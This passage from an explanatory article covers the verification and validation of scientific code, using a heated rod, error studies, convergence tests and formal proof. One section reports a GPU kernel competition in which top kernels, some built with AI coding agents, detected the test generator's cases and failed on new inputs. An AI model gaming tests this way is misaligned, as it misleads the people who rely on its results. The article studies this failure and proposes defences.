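# Verifying scientific code and validating scientific models: what each can establish, and what follows for machine learning

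## What lies between a scientific model and the number a computer prints?

Scientific code is any program whose output serves as evidence about some part of the world. Examples include climate simulations and programs that compute stresses in a bridge or analyse measurements from a clinical trial. Several steps separate the world from the number on the screen, and a different kind of error can enter at each. Scientists and engineers look for these errors with two kinds of checks. Verification tests whether the program correctly solves the intended equations, and validation tests whether those equations describe the world well enough for their purpose.

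### A heated rod, from metal to printout

Imbert and Ardourel (2022), in *Formal Verification, Scientific Code, and the Epistemological Heterogeneity of Computational Science*, list the tasks involved. Someone designs a model of a target system, works out mathematical and computational techniques for exploring it, writes the code, runs it on a suitable machine, and interprets the results as information about the system. A heated metal rod is a simple example that involves all of these tasks. An electric heater warms the rod along its length, and blocks of ice keep both ends at 0 °C. We want to find the temperature at the middle of the rod once it stops changing.

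The physical rod is the target system. The first step replaces it with a mathematical model. Heat flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to the slope of the temperature. Once nothing changes any more, the heat leaving each short piece of the rod must exceed the heat entering it by exactly what the heater supplies there. Together these give

−k u″(x) = f(x) for 0 < x < 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0,

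where x is the position along the rod (of length 1), u the temperature, k the conductivity of the metal and f the heat supplied at each point. Model error enters here. A real rod loses some heat through its sides and its conductivity drifts as it warms, and the equation has no term for either. Input error enters too, because somebody has to supply k and f. The value of k may come from a handbook entry for a slightly different alloy.

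With k = 1 and f(x) = 100π² sin(πx), in suitable units, the equation can be solved exactly by hand. The solution is u(x) = 100 sin(πx), so the model predicts a temperature of 100 degrees in the middle. Most equations in research have no such formula for their solution, so people write programs to solve them.

A computer cannot store a temperature for every point of a line. The next step therefore keeps only the temperatures u₀, u₁, …, uₙ at equally spaced grid points a distance h apart, and replaces the second derivative with a combination of neighbouring values, the central difference:

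k (−uᵢ₋₁ + 2uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁) / h² = f(xᵢ).

This is the discretised algorithm. For h = 1/4 it consists of three equations in three unknowns, and solving them gives a temperature of 105.3 degrees at the middle of the rod. The extra 5.3 degrees are discretisation error, which comes from replacing a continuous equation with a finite set of numbers. At h = 1/8 the answer is 101.3, and at h = 1/16 it is 100.3. Each halving of h cuts the error to about a quarter, because the largest term that the central difference leaves out is proportional to h². The exponent, two, is the scheme's order of accuracy, and convergence tests rely on it.

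Three equations are easy to solve directly, but with millions, programs often start from a guess, improve it step by step and stop when the changes look small. Stopping before reaching the exact solution leaves an iterative error. Roy's encyclopedia entry *Verification* gives an example from fluid flow through a bed of small spheres. To get the pressure gradient right to within 0.01%, the solver had to continue until the imbalance left in the equations had fallen to about a millionth of its starting value.

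Then a programmer writes the source code and may make a mistake. Suppose an indexing error makes the program read the heat supply one grid point too far to the left. On a grid of a hundred intervals, the program still prints 99.96 degrees for the middle of the rod, close to the exact answer of 100, because the problem is symmetric. A quarter of the way along, it prints 70.0 where the exact answer is 70.7. Anyone who checks only the middle, the one point of interest, will miss the mistake.

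A compiler, itself a program, then translates the source code into instructions for a particular machine. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, lists compilers, operating systems, and input and output files among the places where programming errors can occur.

Finally, the computer does the arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits (about sixteen in the usual double precision) and rounds the result of most operations. One rounding is harmless, but on a fine grid neighbouring temperatures are nearly equal, so subtracting them cancels their leading digits and leaves the digits affected by rounding. Liu, Möller and Schuttelaars (2019), in *Balancing truncation and round-off errors in practical FEM*, measured the effect on one-dimensional problems like the rod, using finite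 elements, a method closely related to the difference scheme above. In the standard version of the method, the rounding error started near 10⁻¹⁶ and grew with the square of the number of unknowns. With errors of that size, the best grid for the rod would have roughly ten thousand intervals, and a finer grid would give a worse answer. This estimate is crude because, as *A practical algorithm to minimize the overall error in FEM computations* (2022) cautions, rounding coefficients fitted to a few one-dimensional cases may not carry over to others. Still, Liu and colleagues report that the common rule of thumb is to refine the grid as far as the hardware allows.

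A single conversion between number formats can also cause a failure. According to Imbert and Ardourel, the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight ended in disaster in 1996 because its software converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer. A signed 16-bit integer cannot exceed 32,767.

| Step | Error that can enter | Check meant to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Rod to equation | Model error | Validation |
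| Values for k, f and the end temperatures | Input error | Separate measurement; calibration, if a value is unknown |
| Equation to difference scheme | Discretisation error; a faulty scheme | Solution verification for the size of the error; code verification for the scheme |
| Solving the equations | Iterative error | Solution verification |
| Scheme to source code | Programming error | Code verification; formal verification |
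| Source code to compiled program | Compiler error | Tests on the compiled program |
| Program to printed result | Rounding; hardware faults | Solution verification; a repeat run on another machine |

### What each check does

Checking a program requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A specification for the rod program might require it to take k, f and n and return temperatures that satisfy the difference equations to within one part in a million.

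Code verification means checking that a program correctly implements its intended equations and algorithm, usually by running it on problems with known answers. Comparing the whole temperature profile, not just its peak, with 100 sin(πx) would reveal the indexing slip.

Solution verification means estimating the numerical error in a particular result when the exact answer is unknown. If there were no formula for the rod, a team could still use the fall from 105.3 to 101.3 between the two coarsest grids, together with the scheme's order of accuracy, to estimate that about 1.3 degrees of error remain, which is very nearly right. A team can verify its code once for a given set of options, but every substantially new simulation needs its own error estimate.

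The boundary between code verification and solution verification varies a little from author to author. Roy places both algorithm flaws and coding mistakes under code verification. Oberkampf and Trucano suggest using "code verification" for finding programming errors, and they group discretisation, iteration and rounding under solution verification.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a formal specification, with a computer checking or finding the proof. Imbert and Ardourel describe it as two tasks. Someone first writes the desired properties in a formal language that software can read. Tools then establish whether the program has those properties, for instance by searching every state of a finite model of the program or by deriving the properties as theorems. A proof about the rod program covers every rod that the specification allows, not just the rods that somebody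 tested.

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observations. If k is unknown, one can measure the temperature at the middle of the rod and vary k until the program prints the same value. Validation means comparing a model with observations to check that it is accurate enough for a stated purpose. An error of one degree may not matter for choosing insulation but may be far too large for building an instrument.

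Validation needs observations that were not used to tune the model, since a model will naturally reproduce the readings it was tuned to. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the order of work with a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. The modeller first calibrates the unknown friction under the ice against measured surface speeds, then validates the model by comparing its output with the rate at which the glacier's grounding line moved over the past decade. The goal is to predict the change in the glacier's mass by 2100, which no one can observe yet.

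The rod also shows why verification should come first. Suppose its true conductivity is 1 and someone calibrates k on the coarse grid, with h = 1/4. The program's temperatures are 5.3% too high on that grid, and temperature is inversely proportional to k, so the calibration gives k = 1.053. The printed temperature now matches the thermometer at the middle, and the temperatures at the other two interior grid points would match too. With the same k on a grid of a hundred intervals, the program puts the middle at about 95 degrees, because the error in k no longer cancels the error from the coarse grid. Oberkampf and Trucano warn of this kind of cancellation and treat verification as the first step of validation, though philosophers dispute whether verification and validation can be separated so cleanly in practice.

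### Three meanings of "validation"

Much confusion arises because different fields use the word "validation" for different activities. In software engineering, the best-known formula is Barry Boehm's from 1984, quoted in the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. In verification, the developer asks "am I building the product right?", and in validation, "am I building the right product?" Validation in this sense compares the product with what the customer needs, so a program that computes the temperature of a rod could satisfy the customer and pass before anyone had measured a rod's temperature.

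Oberkampf and Trucano report that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defines validation as testing a program to ensure that it complies with specific requirements. A computational physicist would call much of that verification. Oberkampf and Trucano found the IEEE definitions more common in engineering, and predicted lasting confusion wherever software specialists and physicists work together.

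Scientific computing settled on a meaning of "validation" that involves observations. After six years of committee discussion, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics defined it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. Under this definition, accuracy is a matter of degree and depends on the use, so calling a model "validated" without stating the use means little.

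The third meaning comes from machine learning, where a learned model is one whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable constants, called parameters, to data. A neural network is a formula with a great many of these parameters. It takes in a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds others called biases, and applies a simple fixed curve to the results before passing them on. Training starts with random weights and biases and a collection of examples, say ten thousand heated rods with their temperatures. A training program computes the network's output for some of the examples and uses a loss function, often the average squared error, to measure how far the outputs are from the temperatures in those examples. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, shifts every parameter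 slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Jakeman and colleagues note that different random starting values can lead to different final parameters.

Training leaves some choices open, such as the number of layers. Developers usually settle them by training several versions and keeping the one that does best on a set of spare examples, known in machine learning as the "validation set". Because they chose the winner for its score on those examples, that score makes it look better than it is. A fair estimate needs a held-out test, which measures the error on data used in neither the training nor the choice. The European Union's AI Act has made this usage law. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its learning process, and "testing data" as data for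 an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

Researchers use "validation" and "calibration" in different senses. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, read 201 papers on neural networks that diagnose disease from medical images. "Validation" meant tuning alone in 118 of them, testing the finished system in 74, and both in nine. The difference matters to a hospital because performance tends to be lower, often much lower, on outside patients than on the developers' own tuning data. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, replaced the word with "evaluation". Their glossary also uses "calibration" to mean the agreement between predicted and observed outcomes, not the adjustment of parameters.

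Even a perfect result on a held-out test may not validate a model in the scientific sense. If the difference scheme generated the ten thousand training rods, it also generated the held-out ones, so a tiny test error shows only that the network imitates the scheme. Jakeman and colleagues therefore distinguish validation from cross-validation, a standard machine-learning procedure that estimates accuracy on data resembling the training data. From here on, "validation" without quotation marks means comparison with observations for a stated purpose.

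### Two formal objects, or one and the world

An early diagram from the Society for Computer Simulation, which Oberkampf and Trucano reproduce, has three corners: reality, the conceptual model (the equations and everything that goes with them) and the computerised model. Verification compares the computerised model with the conceptual model, while validation compares the computerised model with reality. Oberkampf and Trucano write that in verification, the relationship of the simulation to the real world "is not an ...".

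An equation, a difference scheme and a program text are all formal objects, with exact rules for what follows from them. Whether one of them correctly carries out another is therefore a mathematical question, though it may be a hard one, and the answer does not depend on whether the equation describes a real rod. Validation compares a formal object with a real piece of metal, which people know through imperfect thermometer readings taken at particular places and times. Studying the program cannot reveal whether the rod is losing heat through its sides.

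## How often is scientific code wrong, and what can tests show?

Nobody knows the overall error rate of scientific code, since undiscovered errors aren't counted. But a few close studies of particular collections of programs found errors in code that people were already using for real work.

### Counting the errors

The best-known figures come from *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997), which reports two studies Hatton ran between 1990 and 1994. For the first, companies, government agencies and universities supplied 55 packages in Fortran and 68 in C, about 5.2 million lines in all, from fields such as nuclear engineering, medical systems and aerospace. All the packages were in regular use.

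Hatton checked the programs without running them, using a static analyser, a tool that reads source code much as a compiler does. It searched for about a hundred misuses of the language that tend to cause failures, such as using a variable before giving it a value or passing a subroutine arguments that do not match its definition. Mismatched arguments turned up about once in every 7 calls in Fortran and once in every 37 in C. Counting only serious faults, Hatton found one for every 86 executable lines of Fortran, or about 12 per thousand. For C, the detailed figures give one in 205 lines, or about five per thousand, although the figure in Hatton's conclusion is eight. The rates showed no visible relation to the field or to how critical the software was.

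A fault of this kind may never do any harm. For example, a program that uses a variable without a starting value can run correctly on a machine that fills new memory with zeros, then go wrong on another machine. The first study therefore counted faults that could cause errors, but did not measure how wrong the results were.

The second study compared the outputs of programs that process seismic recordings, which companies use to look for oil and gas. Competing companies had secretly written their own software for many of the same published algorithms, so Hatton and a collaborator, Andy Roberts, had nine independent programs for one task. They gave all nine the same recordings, fixed every user setting in a 46-page document, and compared the outputs after each of 14 standard steps. After the first step, which only reads the tape and converts the number format, the programs agreed to within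 about 0.001%. By the time a geologist would start work, the spread between them had reached around 100%, leaving about one significant figure in common, while geologists sometimes rely on two or three. Experienced geoscientists who saw the nine outputs confirmed that they supported different readings of the rock, and Hatton says such a difference could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

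Hatton attributes the spread to software faults, and the evidence is fairly strong. In an earlier study, one package's results agreed to four figures across different machines and compilers, so hardware and compilers could explain little of the spread. Some outputs were shifted by one or two samples, as an indexing error like the one in the rod program would cause. Hatton removed these shifts before computing the differences, so they do not inflate the 100%. The team also reported several discrepancies to the packages' developers, who found a fault each time, and fixing it removed the discrepancy. However, the team left many other discrepancies untraced. Raw seismic recordings also usually contain at least as much noise as signal, so other fields may be less affected.

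Disagreement between the packages grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the abstract of Hatton and Roberts's 1994 paper, reprinted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021). The abstract also describes the disagreement as non-random, so nobody could count on averaging the nine outputs to cancel the errors. The packages disagreed two to seven times as much on a further 20 algorithms, which had looser definitions that varied from company to company. Part of the disagreement therefore came from the lack of an exact specification.

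These figures are thirty years old and come from large programs in two languages. More recent evidence covers a very different sort of scientific code, the short scripts social scientists use to analyse data. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), published in *Nature*, teams of researchers re-examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. They found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles. Many of the errors did not affect the conclusions, but the serious ones included large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabelled main variable. The sample was not random and leaned towards journals with strict rules. Many authors had also shared only cleaned data, so the teams could not check the cleaning, and the true error rate is probably higher.

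The same teams reproduced the published numbers in about 85% of cases. The two figures are compatible because running a faulty program again reproduces the fault. As Hinsen (2014) explains in *Computational science*, repeating a computation with the authors' own code shows that the code produces their results, but not that it does what the article describes.

It is hard to tell from outside how much testing such code gets. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, reports that developers of scientific software rarely test it systematically. In *Improving Science That Uses Code*, Thimbleby (2023) examined 32 papers that relied on code, published in three journals in July 2020. None offered evidence that anyone had tested the code properly. Authors may test code without writing about it, but readers usually couldn't check. Only 12 of the papers made any code available, and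 another eight offered it on request. Thimbleby requested it and had received none after almost three years.

### Why wrong answers go unnoticed

In 2019, chemists at the University of Hawai'i found a bug in the Willoughby–Hoye scripts, which dated from 2014. The scripts help chemists identify a molecule by calculating its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals. A flexible molecule can take several shapes (conformers), and the calculation averages over them, giving more weight to those with lower energy. As Chemistry World explains, each conformer's energy was in one file and its NMR value in another, and the scripts matched the files correctly only if the operating system supplied them in sorted order, which some systems do not do. According to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*, the same calculation gave the correct value, 173.2 parts per million (ppm),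 on Windows 10 and one version of macOS, but 172.7 on a later version of macOS and 172.4 on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Computing's headline put the number of studies possibly affected in the hundreds, but how badly the error affected them is less clear. The Hawai'i team's own values were off by less than 1 ppm, but the scripts could mix up any two conformers, so the errors for other molecules could be much larger.

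A chemist who saw 172.4 on the screen had no particular reason to doubt it. Software testers call any means of telling a right output from a wrong one an "oracle", and the lack of one is the oracle problem. It is acute in science because people run simulations and analyses to learn something they do not know. Imbert and Ardourel contrast code with a pen, whose owner notices at once when it runs dry. A program with an error usually goes on printing numbers. *scicode-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for finding methodological mistakes in scientific Python code, calls errors that produce plausible but wrong results the most dangerous class.

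Without an oracle, people judge results by what they expect. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested whether this affects which coding errors people catch. They had 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank analyse data from an imaginary trial of a teaching programme. The applicants first read about six real trials, all with positive effects. In the data they then received, 99 stood for a missing test score, as an accompanying file explained. With the 99s removed, the programme had almost no effect. With the 99s left in as scores, half the applicants would see a significant positive effect, in line with the six trials, and the other half a significant negative one. Each applicant later analysed a second data set in which the error pushed the result the other way.

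Among the applicants who could run the basic analysis, 7.8% noticed the problem when the wrong answer looked as expected. An unexpected answer raised this share by about 1.4 percentage points, which Ferman and Finamor report as an increase of "almost 20%". This result is shaky because its two-sided p-value is about 0.05 and it depends on an unplanned comparison that uses the second data set. The planned comparison gave an increase of 1.0 percentage point with a p-value of 0.61. If the effect is real, errors that support what researchers already believe would survive more often than errors that contradict it, which would bias the literature toward those beliefs.

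That caution doesn't apply to the low base rate. Fewer than one applicant in ten caught a documented trap, even when the result contradicted everything they had just read. Research teams have months and colleagues, unlike these test-takers, but they also miss errors. Ferman and Finamor cite Reinhart and Rogoff's 2010 paper on public debt and economic growth, whose widely cited finding later proved incorrect. A spreadsheet error had left out some of the data.

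### Choosing the answer first

One way around the oracle problem is to test the program on a question whose answer is known. A textbook may supply one for the simplest equations. For other equations, the tester can use the method of manufactured solutions, which starts by picking a formula for the answer. The tester puts the formula into the equation, calculates what input would produce it, then runs the program on that input and checks whether the output matches the formula.

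On the heated rod this takes one line. Pick u(x) = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends as the ice requires. Differentiating twice gives u″(x) = −π² sin(πx), so with k = 1 the equation −k u″ = f calls for a heat supply of f(x) = π² sin(πx). (This is the earlier rod with the heater turned down a hundredfold, so the temperature peaks at 1.)

The method matters more when we can't solve the equation for the temperature by hand. Suppose the conductivity rises with temperature, k = 1 + u, so that the equation becomes −((1 + u) u′)′ = f. For most heat supplies f, there is no simple formula for the temperature u. But substituting u = sin(πx) into the left-hand side gives f(x) = π² (sin(πx) − cos(2πx)). This function is negative in the outer sixth of the rod at each end, so the heater would have to cool the metal there. That is unrealistic, but it doesn't affect the test, which only checks whether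 the program solves the equation.

Even a correct program will not match sin(πx) exactly, because of discretisation error, and a tolerance such as "within 1%" is a poor test. The table gives the largest error at any grid point, on three grids, for a correct rod program and two faulty ones. The first faulty program multiplies k by 1.01 because of a mistake in a unit conversion. The second has the indexing error from the earlier example.

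| Program | h = 0.1 | h = 0.05 | h = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.00827 | 0.00206 | 0.00051 |
| k multiplied by 1.01 | 0.00172 | 0.00786 | 0.00939 |
| Heat supply read one point to the left | 0.0917 | 0.0397 | 0.0182 |

On the coarsest grid, the program with the wrong conductivity is almost five times as accurate as the correct one. The coarse grid makes temperatures 0.83% too high, the extra conductivity makes them 0.99% too low, and the two errors nearly cancel. The wrong program would also pass the 1% test on every grid, because its error levels off at 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.99%, as the grid gets finer.

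Refining the grid exposes it. The central difference has second-order accuracy, so halving h should divide the error by about four. The order that a program actually achieves follows from the errors E on two successive grids:

p = log₂ (E(h) / E(h/2)).

For the correct program this gives 2.0 both times. For the program with the wrong conductivity the error grows, so p is negative. For the program with the indexing slip, the error shrinks towards zero, and the answers would be acceptable on a fine enough grid, but each halving of h only roughly halves the error. First-order convergence where theory predicts second-order is enough to show that the program contains a mistake. The test needs a theoretical prediction of the rate, and there is usually none for a neural network.

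A manufactured solution tests only the parts of the program that it uses. Since sin(πx) is zero at both ends, a program that ignored the user's end temperatures and always set them to zero would pass with a perfect second-order result. A test with constant k doesn't check the lines that handle a varying k. Testers therefore choose more complicated formulas that are nonzero at both ends and involve every term of the equation. They also need a new test for each option that a user can switch on. These tests don't check the result of the run the scientist cares about, where the heater is real and the answer is unknown.

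### Checking a result whose answer is unknown

For such a run, Richardson extrapolation estimates the discretisation error from the way the answer changes between grids. Suppose that the computed value T(h) differs from the value it is heading for, T, by a term proportional to hᵖ. Two grids then give two equations, and eliminating the unknown constant leaves

T ≈ T(h/2) − (T(h) − T(h/2)) / (2ᵖ − 1).

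With p = 2, the correction is a third of the change between the grids, which gave the earlier estimate of 1.3 degrees for the original rod. A third grid tests the assumption that p = 2. The rod's middle temperature goes from 105.3 to 101.3 to 100.3 as the grid is refined, so the changes are 4.0 and 1.0, and their ratio is four, as second-order accuracy requires. If the ratio is far from four, the grids are too coarse for the formula or something else is wrong, and the estimate is unreliable.

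Richardson extrapolation estimates the value that the program's results approach as the grid is refined, which need not be the solution of the intended equation. With k multiplied by 1.01, the program would print 104.3, 100.3 and 99.3 degrees on the same three grids. The changes are again 4.0 and 1.0, the order of convergence looks right, and the extrapolated answer is 99.0. Nobody could tell from these results that the true answer is 100, so code verification has to come before solution verification.

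Another check puts the computed answer back into the equations and measures the residual, the amount by which they fail to hold. If a program returns x̂ as the solution to Ax = b, where A is a matrix of known coefficients and b a list of known values, we can multiply A by x̂ and compare the product with b. This takes far less computation than solving the system again. Imbert and Ardourel call it backward error analysis and list it among the ways to detect a wrong solution without knowing the right one. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues recount in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) that Alan Turing was already using the idea in 1948 to bound the error in a computed inverse of a matrix.

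A small residual does not always mean a small error. Take the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001, whose solution is x = 1, y = 1. The wrong answer x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001. The two equations are almost copies of each other, so a tiny change in the numbers on the right moves the solution a long way. The condition number, written κ(A), measures this sensitivity, and it links the two quantities:

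‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ(A) · ‖b − Ax̂‖ / ‖b‖.

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For this pair of equations κ is about 40,000, so the answer can be completely wrong even when the residual is only a few parts in a hundred thousand.

The residual also has to come from code that does not share the mistake. The rod program with the wrong conductivity solves its own wrong equations almost exactly, so a residual computed from the same matrix would be practically zero. A separate routine using the correct conductivity would give a residual of about 1% of the heat supply. Even then, the check covers only the difference equations, which the coarse-grid answer of 105.3 degrees satisfies exactly.

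The check that takes the most work is to have someone else write the program again. Hatton's seismic comparison was a check of this kind, and Hatton's main proposal is that scientists confirm a computed result with at least one independent implementation, as they would a laboratory result. Imbert and Ardourel mention that cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies, found coding errors by comparing different software packages. In the *Nature* study of 110 articles, the teams rewrote 23 of the analyses for different statistical software. Fewer than half matched the original, with three showing major differences and ten showing minor ones. The sample is small, and the teams chose which analyses to rewrite.

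A disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong. In the seismic study, one package was consistently poor, but each of the others was at times the furthest from the rest. Two programs can also agree and both be wrong, because their programmers worked from the same misprinted formula or because people tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points in a problem. Hatton cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

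### What a perfect test score was worth

In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write fast code for graphics processors, held a competition that shows how much a good check can differ from a good test. Entrants had to write a kernel, a short program for a graphics processor, that computed the QR factorisations of many matrices as fast as possible. QR factorisation, a standard step in fitting models to data, writes a matrix A as a product QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length one, and R has only zeros below its diagonal.

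There was no oracle problem here, because residuals settle whether a factorisation is accurate enough. The competition's checker accepted an answer only if all its numbers were finite and

‖R − QᵀA‖₁ ≤ 20nε‖A‖₁ and ‖QᵀQ − I‖₁ ≤ 100nε,

where n is the number of rows, I the identity matrix, ε = 2⁻²³ the relative spacing of single-precision numbers, and ‖·‖₁ a measure of the size of a matrix. The first condition tests whether the factors reproduce A, and the second whether the columns of Q are perpendicular. Each kernel had to pass on 22 test cases and then on 12 more, the scored cases, which also set its time. The winner ran 107 times as fast as the baseline, a routine from the chip maker NVIDIA.

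Fountoulakis and colleagues tested the five fastest kernels on 1,050 new cases. They kept the organisers' checker and test-matrix generator, and used the same model of graphics processor. The cases covered ten families of matrices in seven sizes, all of which the competition had used for scoring.

| Entry | Scored cases failed (of 12) | New cases failed (of 1,050) | Families with a failure (of 10) |
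|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0 | 155 | 9 |
| 2nd place | 0 | 46 | 2 |
| 3rd place | 0 | 327 | 9 |
| 4th place | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5th place | 0 | 357 | 10 |
| NVIDIA baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline, input rounded to 8 bits of precision | 8 | 619 | 10 |

Some failures were severe. At three of the seven sizes, the winning kernel returned infinities or other non-numbers for every rank-deficient matrix, meaning one in which some columns are linear combinations of others.

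Luck probably doesn't explain the perfect scores. Two of the five kernels failed about a third of the time, and a kernel with that failure rate would pass twelve random inputs less than once in a hundred tries. Entrants could resubmit repeatedly and keep whatever passed and ran fastest, so the scored cases were not a random sample for them. Four of the five kernels contain code that detects the generator's constructions at the scored sizes and handles them differently. One checks four matrices in a batch and, if they fit the pattern of a nearly rank-deficient family, factors only 768 of the 1,024 columns. Developers who choose a neural network by its score on the "validation set" get an inflated score in much the same way.

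The audit can't establish whether AI was to blame for the failures. The organisers had invited entries from "you and your agents", and two participants, both new to QR, reported that they had built their kernels with AI coding agents. One came twelfth and fell outside the audit. The other came fifth, after nearly 2,000 experiments in fifteen days, and that kernel had the most failures of the five audited. It is unclear how much the other four entrants relied on agents, and the audit had no comparison group of handwritten kernels. The agents clearly increased the number of attempts, so a test that a person might try to satisfy twenty times now has to withstand thousands of tries.

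Fountoulakis and colleagues did not rerun the QR failures on a fresh system, so a few of them may be one-off events. In their parallel audit of another operation, one kernel failed on 85 inputs and then passed all fifteen reruns, for reasons nobody has explained. The main result is unlikely to depend on a few one-off failures. About a tenth of the 1,050 cases repeated an earlier input, and none of the repeats changed a verdict.

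The last row of the table shows a test of the checker itself. Fountoulakis and colleagues deliberately degraded the baseline by rounding its input to 8 significant bits instead of the usual 24. The checker detected this on small matrices, rejecting all 300 outputs at two of the smaller sizes, but it rejected only 49 of 450 at the three largest sizes. The tolerance, 20nε, grows with n, as is usual for such checks. At n = 4,096 it is two and a half times as large as the error from rounding the input, so a kernel could discard two-thirds of the significant bits in a large matrix and usually pass.

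Better tests would help with some of this. Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS*, propose hiding test cases at random places inside larger matrices. (The BLAS are the standard routines for operations such as multiplying matrices.) A routine written to treat the test cases specially would first have to search for them, which would use up the time the special treatment was meant to save. They think aggressive gaming of the tests is more likely from an AI than from a human developer, and they have no proof that their design is enough to stop it.

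More tests would also help, and the number needed is easy to calculate. If a program fails on a fraction q of inputs, the chance that it passes N random tests is (1 − q)ᴺ. To be 95% confident that q is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 random tests with no failures. A kernel as good as the fourth-placed one, which failed 3 times in 1,050, would pass another 1,050 random tests about one time in twenty. These numbers hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so they don't cover matrices that come from a telescope or a bridge design.

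*Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* applies Karl Popper's view of scientific theories to software. On this view, tests can show that a program is wrong, and repeated tests that find no error add weight to its results without verifying them. A mathematical error bound, by contrast, covers every input that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought to try. Fountoulakis and colleagues are assembling a library of such bounds, with proofs that a computer checks line by line.

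## How is a numerical program proved correct?

A formal proof has to show that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks every step. A loop that adds up a list of n numbers is enough to show how this works:

s = 0; for i from 0 to n − 1: s = s + v[i]

The program's specification has two parts. The precondition is what the proof may assume at the start, here that the list v has at least n entries. The postcondition is what must be true at the end, here that s = v[0] + … + v[n − 1]. Running the loop for every n is impossible, so the proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. Here the invariant is that s equals the sum of the first i entries. It is true at first, because s is zero and no entries have been added. If it is true before one round, it is true before the next, because each round adds exactly one more entry. At the end i equals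 n, so the invariant is the same as the postcondition. A full proof also has to show that the loop stops and never reads past the end of the list.

Even a one-line specification can be wrong. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (Boldo, Clément et al., 2011) discusses a function that squares an integer x, with the postcondition that the result equals x · x. The postcondition uses mathematical integers, which have no size limit, but the function has to store its result in a fixed number of bits. The largest signed 32-bit integer is about 2.1 billion, so the postcondition fails for x = 50,000, whose square is 2.5 billion. Adding a precondition that keeps x small fixes the specification.

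### Techniques for finding the proof

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. So no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever divide by zero, or settle most other questions about what programs do. A verification technique for such questions therefore cannot be fully automatic and also give a correct answer for every program.

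Abstract interpretation gives up precision to cover all the inputs at once, automatically. The tool follows the program through with sets of values, often intervals, instead of single numbers. If x lies between 2 and 4, then x² lies between 4 and 16, so dividing by x² is safe for every such x. However, the intervals can include values that never occur. For x − x + 1, with x in the same range, a simple interval tool treats the two x's as unrelated and gets the interval from −1 to 3. Because that interval contains zero, the tool warns about dividing by an expression that always equals 1. If the tool gives no warning, the program is proved free of the faults it checks for, but a warning may be a false alarm. The technique works well for faults that a program should never have. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) cites work by Patrick Cousot and colleagues, who used it to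 verify that flight-control software was free of floating-point faults.

Model checking searches every state that a finite model of the program can reach. If a state violates the specification, the tool prints the steps that lead to it, which is useful for debugging. With enough time and memory, it always gives an answer about the finite model. It suits questions such as whether two processors can wait for each other forever. But just two double-precision variables have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of values, far too many to visit one at a time. Model-checking a simulation therefore usually means replacing its numbers with something much coarser, and the answer is then about the coarser model.

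Theorem proving can handle almost any property that mathematics can state, but people must do much of the work. Automatic provers can deal with simple statements, such as that an index stays within an array. For harder ones, a person writes the proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Two widely used proof assistants are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). *Trusting Computations* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2012), a companion paper to the 2011 report, illustrates how literal the checking is. One may conclude B from "A" and "if A then B", but not from "A" and "if C then B", even if B happens to be true. Failing to find a proof does not show that the program is wrong.

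*Formalizing Chemical Physics Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) derives a standard formula for how much gas sticks to a surface, once on paper and once in Lean. In the first submitted manuscript, an equation in the derivation on paper had a wrong symbol. The authors and peer reviewers missed it, and a reader of the public draft found it. Lean would have rejected that step. The Lean proof also had to include the assumption that certain quantities are not zero, which the derivation on paper had relied on without stating when dividing by them.

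Pollard (2019) writes that working in a proof assistant typically gives more assurance than model checking but requires rewriting the application in another language. Rewriting isn't always necessary, since Boldo and colleagues verified an existing C program and changed only its comments, where they wrote the specification.

### Why numerical programs are harder

With floating-point numbers, the postcondition of the summing loop is false for most lists. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 gives a number slightly larger than 0.3. The specification therefore has to define how close the result must be, and to what. In a simulation, the result should be close to the solution of a differential equation, which appears nowhere in the program.

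Appel and Kellison (2024), in *VCFloat2*, break the problem up by placing two intermediate objects between the program and the equation. The first is a floating-point model, a mathematical function that performs exactly the same rounded operations as the program, in the same order. The second is a real-valued model, which uses the same formulas without any rounding. A full proof then has to establish that

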